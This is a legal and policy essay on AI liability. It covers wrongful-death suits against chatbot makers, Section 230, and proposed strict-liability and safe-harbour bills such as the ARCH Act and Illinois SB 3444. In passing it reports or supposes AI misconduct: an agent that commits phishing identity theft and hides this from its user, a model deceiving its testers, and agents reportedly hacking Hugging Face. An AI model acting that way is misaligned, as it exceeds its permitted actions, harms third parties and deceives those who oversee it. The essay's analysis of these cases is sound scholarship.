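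As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of the Raines' claims. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate their case with 11 other suits against OpenAI, and halted all of them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination and Adam's father opposed it, according to the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* later put the number of coordinated suits at 19, and lawyers filed more suits in October.

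### What a plaintiff has to prove

A family that relies on product liability must first persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. Lawyers therefore describe harmful replies as the result of design choices. The petition in the California cases lists a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user and round-the-clock availability. A negligence claim does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product, but it requires proof of carelessness.

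To decide whether a product is defective, American courts often ask whether a safer, affordable design was available. In a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan to take her off her seizure medication, that no doctor had approved the plan, and that she died at the end of it. To argue that a safer design was possible, they point to OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The rulebook makes the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The family says this proves that OpenAI knew how to build the missing safeguard.

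It does show that OpenAI can make some refusals very firm. It is less clear whether a similar rule for medicine would be a better design. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and a complete ban on discussing prescriptions would also stop it from telling someone not to mix two drugs. A narrower rule against planning withdrawal from seizure medication would restrict users much less, so the family has a better chance if it asks for that rule.

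The same trade-off affects the Raine case. If each of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025 had one conversation a week, a detector that was wrong once in 10,000 conversations would raise 70,000 false alarms a week. This is a good argument against calling the police every time, but it does little to justify continuing a conversation when the system is 90 per cent confident that a teenager is in danger.

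A family can instead argue that the company failed to warn of a known risk. In *Garcia*, the mother only had to allege at the first stage that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. At trial she would have needed evidence of what the company knew and what she would have done. OpenAI warns users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts, but this warning about errors does not cover emotional dependence.

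Causation is probably the companies' strongest argument. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the legal link to an earlier wrong, although many make an exception when the defendant could foresee it. The plaintiff also has to show that the chatbot made a real difference. If Adam Raine had been suicidal for years, a jury might conclude that he would have died anyway. His parents can reply that safeguards should protect vulnerable teenagers in particular, and that someone can be at risk for years without dying.

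OpenAI's argument about misuse is weaker. A manufacturer generally has to guard against foreseeable misuse, and a company that scans messages for signs of self-harm has foreseen that users will write them. But a California jury can reduce an award to reflect the victim's share of the fault, even under strict liability.

Free speech is a better defence against some allegations than others. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT led him from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism. A court would be very reluctant to punish a company for discussing Nietzsche with a teenager, just as it would be to punish a library for lending him the books. But the family also says that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, that it alerted nobody, and that on his last night it helped him schedule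 a post for publication after his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The library comparison doesn't help OpenAI much against those allegations, which concern what the product did for a boy in danger.

### St. Clair v. xAI and Section 230

In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued Elon Musk's company xAI in New York. She alleged that its chatbot Grok had produced sexually explicit images of her at the request of users of X, Musk's social media platform, and had continued after she objected. She said one request used a photograph of her at 14, fully clothed. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" (Delouya, 2026, *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*).

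St. Clair's claims include strict liability for a design defect, negligence, public nuisance and breach of statutory privacy rights. Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that she sued Grok's maker, not the people who typed the requests. Causation is much simpler than in a suicide case, because if Grok made the image, nobody needs to reconstruct a victim's state of mind to see where it came from. Damages are harder, because product liability developed around physical injury and St. Clair is claiming for distress and loss of privacy.

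The obvious defence to a suit over images on a social network is Section 230, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user uploads a defamatory post to X, the victim can sue the user but generally not X. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create.

That exception is a serious problem for chatbot companies. Grok makes the new image even when a user supplies the photograph and instruction, and ChatGPT composes its own replies. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. Section 230 is a stronger defence where a chatbot quotes a web page accurately, or where X only hosts an image that a user posted. No appeals court has settled how Section 230 applies to generated content.

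xAI's most effective response so far has been about where to hold the argument. It countersued St. Clair in Texas, claiming that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute there. On 20 October 2026 a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss that suit, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. No ruling on St. Clair's own product claims appears to have followed by December. In September a judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by other women over Grok's images or to move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported.

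### When a user attacks somebody else

Some newer suits concern people hurt by a chatbot's user. Survivors of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and relatives of the dead, have sued OpenAI in federal court. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

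In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two readers who had relied on it and eaten poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that failed to do what it was designed to do might be one. In Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot User's Death Spurs Legal Query*, an official of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, compared chatbots to the encyclopedia. The comparison works well for a chatbot that states when a campus is busiest, but badly for one that helps a user improve a plan to kill people, because an encyclopedia receives no information about its reader's plans.

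These cases matter for catastrophic risk because the victims were not users of the chatbot, and the victims of a mass attack would not be either. American law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. If the Florida plaintiffs persuade a court to make an exception, developers will have a financial reason to look for users who are planning violence. A win for OpenAI will make it harder for victims of a much larger attack to sue under existing law.

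### Bills that would settle the questions

In September 2025 Garcia (2025) testified to a Senate committee about chatbots whose memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Later that month Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would apply the usual product liability claims, including design defect and failure to warn, to AI systems nationwide. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. Companies that deploy another party's system could also be liable if they misused it.

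Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar product claims in a much broader draft AI bill in March 2026. Her draft would also give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and would repeal Section 230. Repeal would do little for families like the Raines, since the section probably doesn't protect text generated by a company's own model, but it would greatly affect every website that hosts other people's posts. Neither proposal has become law.

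The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, classifies a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It attributes harmful outputs to the model even if nobody foresaw them. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct contributed to the harm could each owe the victim the full damages, which they would then divide among themselves. The bill also voids any contract term that fixes in advance where a victim must sue, the kind of clause xAI is using against St. Clair.

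The model bill still requires a defect. To decide whether there was one, a court would consider the developer's testing, its security and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time to prevent the harm. An off switch that nobody could use quickly enough would not protect the developer from liability. Developers would have to keep their safety records for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records were unfavourable to them. Under these rules, many of SB 1047's precautions, including the shutdown capability, would become evidence in a lawsuit, but only after somebody had been hurt.

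A company could reasonably complain that it wouldn't know in advance how much testing was enough, since neither complying with regulations nor following state-of-the-art practice would guarantee a defence. The rule on outputs is also open to a constitutional challenge, because it drops Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses. A state can declare a chatbot a product, but it can't override Section 230 or the First Amendment, and Congress can change only Section 230. Whatever bill passes, families would still have to prove that the chatbot's replies contributed to the harm.

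### Do these suits make a catastrophe less likely?

Several safety changes followed the suits. After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though Thubron reports that it relaxed restrictions related to mental health a month later. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, while *Garcia* was pending. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many of the complaints, from its consumer app in February 2026. The companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from legislators, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Little of xAI's change can be attributed to St. Clair's suit, because xAI had announced limits on Grok's editing of images of real people before she sued, after a public backlash.

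All of these measures deal with injuries that had already reached a court or the newspapers. They overlap a little with protection against catastrophe. A company that learns to notice a suicidal user in a long conversation has built some of what it needs to notice one who is planning a massacre. This helps much less with a user who asks calm, technical questions about growing a pathogen, because recognising that danger requires expertise in biology rather than psychology. It does not help prevent the theft of a model's weights.

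Legal pressure also affects which safety work a company pays for. Suppose a developer can afford one more team. A team that improves how its chatbot responds to teenagers in distress might reduce the damages the company pays next year, while a team that checks whether the next model could help someone build a weapon would not, even though that work might eventually save many lives.

Many warning signs of a catastrophe are near misses that would never lead to a lawsuit by an individual, because someone who hasn't been injured has no claim. For example, a model might deceive its testers or give a terrorist cell useful help before the police arrest its members, or a company might discover that it can't shut down a system quickly.

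State attorneys general have more freedom, because they can often sue over misleading claims to consumers without proving that a product caused a particular death. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe while releasing models without enough testing and breaking a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. A victory on those points could improve safety well beyond conversations with children, but it could also lead companies to promise less.

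The complaints also cite the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the state of Iowa has added a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents. Of the chatbot suits, Iowa's deals most directly with the dangers that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

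## Proposals for strict liability for catastrophic harm

Even after a mass attack, a developer that had used the best available safeguards could probably defeat claims for negligence or a defective product. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures that the Future of Life Institute released in July 2026, would remove that defence. A frontier developer whose model caused a catastrophe would have to pay for the damage however careful it had been.

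### The ARCH Act

The bill classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that already makes blasting firms liable for damage to buildings. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run, the same threshold California uses. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries count whether they occur in one event or over twelve months across all of a developer's models.

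Because of this running total, the bill covers more than sudden disasters. If a company's chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year, those deaths would count as a catastrophic harm. So would 100 deaths from bad medical advice, even if the same chatbot's good advice had saved 10,000 lives. But a family would presumably have to prove both that the chatbot caused their relative's death and that at least 99 other deaths belonged in the total, so these claims would be very hard to win.

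If one frontier developer trains a base model and another fine-tunes it, the bill would make each liable to victims for the full damages. Suppose such a model does $2 billion of damage, and a court attributes 70 per cent of it to the first company, which is bankrupt. The second must pay the whole $2 billion and is left with a $1.4 billion claim that the first cannot pay. This rule protects victims and gives a frontier developer a reason to check the finances and safety record of any company whose model it builds on.

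The bill exempts almost everybody else from strict liability, including businesses that deploy a model, cloud providers, distributors, universities and ordinary users. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. The bill voids those contracts. Victims could still sue a careless deployer for negligence under existing law, but if a startup removed a model's safeguards and a disaster followed, only the original developer would be strictly liable.

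A developer that publishes its model's weights would be strictly liable for any "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophe that the model or its derivatives caused within five years. It is unclear whether this provision narrows the general rule or adds to it. The general rule has no foreseeability test and no five-year limit, so if the provision narrows it, a company would face less liability for publishing its weights than for keeping them on its own servers. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, since a company cannot take back weights once it has published them.

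The text is also unclear about whether developers are liable when someone misuses a model. It covers harm "caused by" a frontier model, and a developer would argue that a terrorist who used the model caused the harm. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering models that "materially enable" a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute cites help with developing a bioweapon as an example of the danger, so it evidently means to include misuse, but a court would start with the statute's wording.

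The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets, and it sets no cap on damages.

### Bills in Rhode Island and Vermont

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, from 2025, would apply strict liability to harm that an AI system's user could not have foreseen. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped to design the bill, gives an example in *The case for AI liability* (2025). A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal people's identities with phishing emails, and it hides what it has done, so the user could not have known. To hold the developer liable under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it should have taken, and there may not be one.

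Under S 358, as Weil describes it, the victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would have been a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) if a human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay. Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, so unless the developer rebutted the presumption, the court would presume that the agent had the mental state a court would infer from the same conduct in a person.

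The developer's care is irrelevant under this rule, but the victim still has to show that the model behaved wrongly. Weil's account includes no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a single stolen identity could be enough. The bill would do much less after a mass attack, because the developer pays only when the users are innocent, which excludes a terrorist who uses the model to cause harm intentionally.

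Vermont's H.792 is a negligence bill, although its opening section warns that AI systems can be "inherently dangerous". Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), a developer is liable only if the plaintiff proves that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, the warnings or an express promise about safety. In a design case, the plaintiff must also show that a practical alternative would have reduced the danger. A product is presumed not to be defective if its developer has tested it, reduced and disclosed foreseeable risks and kept detailed records, which gives developers a mild liability shield. The introduced version also requires the plaintiff to prove that the developer did account for foreseeable uses. This is presumably a drafting error, since it would make a victim prove part of the developer's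 defence.

| | ARCH Act | Rhode Island S 358 | Vermont H.792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm covered** | Mass death or injury, over $1 billion in damage, or major disruption of infrastructure | Injury from conduct that would be a tort if a human did it | Physical, financial, reputational or serious emotional harm |
| **What the victim must prove** | The model caused the harm | The model behaved wrongly and its users were innocent | The developer was careless |
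| **Reasonable care is a defence** | No | No | Yes |
| **A terrorist uses the model** | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered only if the developer was careless |

### The risk that remains after reasonable care

Weil's argument for strict liability starts from the narrow questions courts ask in negligence cases. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, checking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build such a model when so little is known about controlling one. A company that followed every established practice would therefore not be liable for harm from the risks that remain.

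Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth $5 billion to its developer and that, after every standard precaution, it still carries an expected harm to strangers of $1 billion. Releasing it is reasonable because the benefit exceeds the harm. Under negligence, the strangers therefore bear the $1 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would still release the model, but would also have a reason to spend $200 million on new research that would halve the remaining risk, even though no court would have called it careless for skipping that research.

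Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School thinks Weil underestimates negligence. He points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts can hold a company liable for selling a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it had released a dangerous model because nobody knew how to make it safer would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence. The developers have all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

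He is right about a model that nobody should have released. In the invented example, however, releasing the model was reasonable, and the model still harms strangers. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether the developer should pay for that harm.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability mainly because developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. A chatbot that explains the safe dose of a common medicine may prevent many overdoses, but its developer earns nothing extra for this. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody uses that answer to harm themselves, it will make the chatbot refuse far too often. Weil proposes solving this problem by subsidising beneficial AI development separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about whether to allow a particular answer, and that no legislature could design a subsidy for every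 useful answer.

This is a strong argument against strict liability for every harm. It has less force against the ARCH Act, which leaves most ordinary misuse to existing law, though the Act's running total could bring deaths from medical advice back under strict liability. The argument also applies to some dangerous capabilities. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker shut down a power grid, but it can also help the grid's operator fix those flaws first. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm from the attack without rewarding it for the repairs.

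A rule like Weil's would probably need a statute. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier development with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, for which courts already impose strict liability. But the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, does not count activities in "common usage" as abnormally dangerous. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but more will be able to as costs fall, so training could come into common usage. Courts have also generally refused to impose this kind of liability on people for selling dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to using them. A legislature can override both limits, as the ARCH Act's declaration is meant to do.

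### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for the risk of a much larger disaster. The money would be collected early because no liability rule can make a company pay $10 trillion that it does not have. Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish very bad behaviour. Weil identifies the limits on these damages as one of two main faults in current law, along with the need to prove negligence. AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) summarises the idea as letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic".

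Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that its developer could pay for, and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 0.01 per cent of $10 trillion, or $1 billion. Courts can collect that money only if the smaller accident happens, so they must divide it by the 1 per cent chance of the accident, which gives punitive damages of $100 billion per accident. In general, if the accident has probability p, and the catastrophe has probability q and would do harm H, the award is qH/p.

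Before releasing the model, the developer's expected liability would be 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. It would then have a reason to spend up to $1 billion on a precaution that removed both risks, even though it could not pay for the catastrophe itself.

The calculation assumes that the developer can pay the $100 billion. A company worth $10 billion could lose only a tenth of that, so its expected payment would be $100 million. The scheme works better when smaller accidents are more common. If the chance of one were 20 per cent, the award would be only $5 billion, which this company could pay. The scheme's usefulness therefore depends on how many smaller accidents come before a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

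The accident and the catastrophe also need to have similar causes. If the developer halved the risk of the accident but left the risk of the catastrophe unchanged, its expected payment would still fall to $500 million. A court could correct for this by doubling the award to $200 billion, but only if it knew that the accident had become less likely.

Estimating the chance of the catastrophe would be harder still. A plaintiff's expert who put it at 0.1 per cent would ask for $1 trillion, while a defence expert who put it at 0.001 per cent would propose $10 billion. Unlike a government setting a tax in advance, the jury would have evidence from the accident, but it would have no past catastrophes against which to check either estimate.

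An award of this kind would also face serious legal obstacles. As Ramakrishnan explains, American courts reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk. Courts would not award them against a careful developer, even one that was strictly liable for the accident. Legislators could change that requirement by statute, but not the limits that the US Supreme Court has found in the Constitution.

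In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the accident caused $100 million of damage, an award of nine times that amount would be $900 million, less than 1 per cent of the award in the example. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Courts may consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff. Nearly all the victims of an imagined catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit, so Weil's award would probably fail under this decision as well as under *State Farm*.

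The ARCH Act does not provide for such awards, and its thresholds leave out most of the smaller accidents that Weil's proposal depends on. An accident that killed 40 people would be a serious warning, but it would not meet the bill's threshold for deaths.

### Insurance and the nuclear model

Ramakrishnan gives an example of how little strict liability does when a company is judgment-proof. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The costs and risks in the table are his, and the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

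| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected loss to the company | Cost plus expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| **Basic** | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| **Advanced** | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| **Comprehensive** | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

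The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but a strictly liable company would choose the basic one because it can lose only its own $5 billion.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give this company a significant reason to choose the advanced or comprehensive programme, but his own numbers support this only if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The company would then pay $50 million and owe nothing, compared with a $60 million total for the basic programme. If courts required the comprehensive programme, a company that cared only about money would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

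Compulsory insurance could change the company's choice. An insurer covering the full $200 billion would have to charge the company at least $2 billion if it ran the basic programme, but only about $200 million if it ran the comprehensive one. The company would then choose the comprehensive programme, provided the insurer could verify which one it was running.

American nuclear power has combined liability with insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, proposes a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Liability is strict, so victims of a serious accident do not have to prove carelessness. It is also exclusive, so only one party is responsible and its suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident. The law caps what the operator owes and requires it to buy insurance.

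Trout would apply this system to frontier developers for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. This definition would cover some of the smaller accidents that the ARCH Act leaves out. He would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets. He thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably reduce frontier work without making companies more careful.

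One of his reasons for compulsory insurance is that the developers that most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, because they spend less time and money on precautions. A premium makes them pay now for a risk that they might otherwise ignore, and insurance gives the insurer a reason to check their work. There have been too few nuclear accidents for insurers to calculate premiums from past losses, so they model the possible causes of an accident and send specialised engineers to inspect the plants. A single insurance pool provides the third-party cover, so an operator cannot switch to a less demanding insurer.

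Trout also describes how the nuclear industry polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When the managers of one company ignored the institute's warnings, it took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. AI developers have no organisation with comparable power over them.

The comparison is limited because a reactor stays in one place, needs a federal licence and cannot be copied like software. Both insurers and a government regulator inspect it, and Trout does not claim that insurance could replace regulation. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the harm can exceed a cap on liability. Under a $200 billion cap, the fund would pay victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe 2 cents for every dollar lost. Private insurers would probably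 not sell that much cover for a single event, and Trout expects governments to take on the risks that nobody will insure.

The ARCH Act would probably do more to prevent a catastrophe if it required insurance. A company with $5 billion and no insurance can lose only $5 billion, whether its liability is unlimited or capped at $200 billion.

### Whether liability discourages testing

Liability can give a company a reason not to look for danger. Suppose a developer is considering a test that might show its model can help someone make a pathogen. If the test does show this and an attack follows, the plaintiffs' lawyers will use the result to show that the model could have caused the harm and that the company knew it. The company's knowledge could also bring punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that lawyers have seen this problem in litigation over toxic substances, where companies have sometimes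 found it safer not to test their products. He considers it especially worrying for AI because so much of what is known about the dangers comes from the developers.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm its model causes even if it did not know about the danger. Weil argues that developers will therefore look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. This works when the company expects victims to trace the harm back to its model. Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability also makes any evidence that helps them do so more damaging to the company, because a plaintiff who proves causation has then proved almost everything needed to win.

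He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that an attacker used the model. If it publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Negligence law discourages publication a little, because a jury could find it careless. Strict liability depends only on whether the model caused the harm, so it doesn't discourage publication in this way. The ARCH Act's five-year rule makes developers responsible for published models but doesn't help victims prove which model was involved.

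A lawsuit could also make a company more reckless. A developer that expects to lose a case and go bankrupt has little left to lose, so it might rush to release a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. A $100 billion punitive award of the kind Weil proposes would create this incentive.

Ramakrishnan suggests some ways for legislatures to reduce these problems. A company that failed to look for a danger, or to hire independent evaluators, could owe extra damages if the danger later caused harm. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired evaluators. These rules would make it riskier to remain ignorant, and personal liability might deter directors even if the company had little left to lose. But he doubts that any of them would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks in advance under independent supervision.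 In 2024 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities had started to appear.

### General-purpose models and innovation

Fei-Fei Li objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that no developer can predict every use of its model, and this objection also applies to strict liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, stresses how broad the possible problems are when a single technology can do almost any intellectual task. Ramakrishnan explains that it is hard to buy insurance against misuse that nobody can foresee.

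Weil's argument partly addresses this, because strict liability requires a developer only to decide whether the model is worth releasing given everything that might go wrong, not to foresee each kind of misuse. Motor insurers do not know which drivers will crash, but they can set a price because they have records on millions of drivers. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so a developer could badly overestimate or underestimate its total risk.

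Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes letting developers opt in to certification by government-supervised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. His proposal resembles the early draft of California's SB 813. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for mass harm. Ball's plan might produce better precautions than lawsuits after harm occurs, but victims would lose compensation when a certified developer's safeguards failed.

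Ball's case against strict liability is partly historical. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, American judges greatly expanded product liability in the mid-twentieth century because they expected manufacturers to compete on safety. Ball thinks this failed. Vaccine makers left the market, medical malpractice premiums rose by 30 per cent a year in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and towns removed diving boards from swimming pools because they could not get insurance. He concedes that nobody can say how many lives the change saved, which makes it hard to call the whole policy a failure. In a later part of the series, he accepts that people who want liability for AI "have a point".

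Most of his examples, such as the town with the diving board, concern ordinary accidents and small defendants. The ARCH Act would apply to a handful of rich companies after a mass disaster, and would exempt small AI developers. Vaccines are a better comparison, because liability for injuries can bankrupt a vaccine's maker even when the vaccine saves many more people than it hurts. Congress eventually addressed this by creating a no-fault fund to compensate injured patients and limiting lawsuits against manufacturers.

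Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas, worries that different state liability rules would slow innovation and hurt smaller developers. He also thinks it is too early to apply tort law to AI, because the norms are still forming, and that judges lack the expertise to apply it consistently. He therefore supported the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as Frazier believes, companies will still want to build it even if they must pay for the harm it does. Weil also argues that disagreement about the dangers strengthens the case for liability, because a court can make a company pay for an actual injury without first settling how dangerous AI is in general.

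Weil also argues that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state rules, since a company has no compliance requirements to follow and only has to make its products safe enough. That holds for a company's daily operations, but the damages it might owe could still vary by state. The Future of Life Institute wrote the ARCH Act to cover any model that people in the state can use, even if the disaster happens elsewhere. If courts allowed that, the state with the most generous damages could determine how much companies owe for disasters anywhere in the country. Weil himself sees a case for a federal liability rule, which could also require insurance.

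Neither side offers much data on innovation, but there is some from medical implants. When a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. After further lawsuits over silicone breast implants, DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that American patenting of implants then fell by about 36 per cent relative to other medical devices, while patenting of the materials did not change significantly.

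The implant makers suffered because their suppliers feared being sued, so exempting businesses that build on AI models from liability would not necessarily protect them. However, DuPont earned very little from implants and could easily give up the business. A frontier developer cannot stop offering models without closing, so it is more likely to refuse particular customers, such as a laboratory that wants help designing vaccines. The study measured patents rather than patients' health, so it does not show whether the undeveloped implants would have helped more people than they hurt.

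## Illinois SB 3444: a bill to limit liability for mass harm

Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected even careless developers from liability for a catastrophe, as long as they had published a safety plan and a report on their model. The ARCH Act, by contrast, would impose strict liability. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026 with OpenAI's support. By the end of May, the bill had stalled in committee and OpenAI had disowned its main provision.

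### What the bill covered

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing power. California's SB 1047 required a model to meet both thresholds. SB 3444's broader definition extends its liability protection to more companies, whereas the same definition in SB 1047 would have put duties on more of them.

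The bill defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. These thresholds are close to the ARCH Act's. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct that the model engaged in without meaningful human intervention and that would be a crime if a person did it.

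SB 3444 would therefore not cover a nerve-agent attack that killed 20 people, and the victims' families could sue the developer under ordinary law. The bill would also not cover a cyberattack that human hackers directed, however much damage it did. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* discussed the bill alongside a Florida investigation into whether ChatGPT had helped the man accused of the Florida State University shooting. SB 3444 would not have applied to that attack, which killed two people.

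The bill does not require all 100 victims to be harmed in the same event. A developer facing many smaller lawsuits might therefore try to add the victims together to reach the threshold, whereas under the ARCH Act the victims would want the higher total. The developer's argument would rarely work for chatbot suicides, because the user takes part in the conversation and no listed weapon is involved.

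### The conditions for protection

A developer would lose its protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means, roughly, knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so ordinary negligence would not remove the protection.

The developer would also have to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report when releasing it. The protocol would summarise the developer's tests, the results that would concern it, its safeguards and its plans for monitoring the model. It would also have to state whether outsiders would assess the model, though the bill would not require them to. The transparency report would summarise the test results and what the developer had done about them. The developer could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information.

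The condition that a developer follow its protocol applies only before release. A developer that promised to monitor its model for signs of an attack and then neglected to do so could apparently keep its protection, unless the neglect was reckless. A developer could also skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

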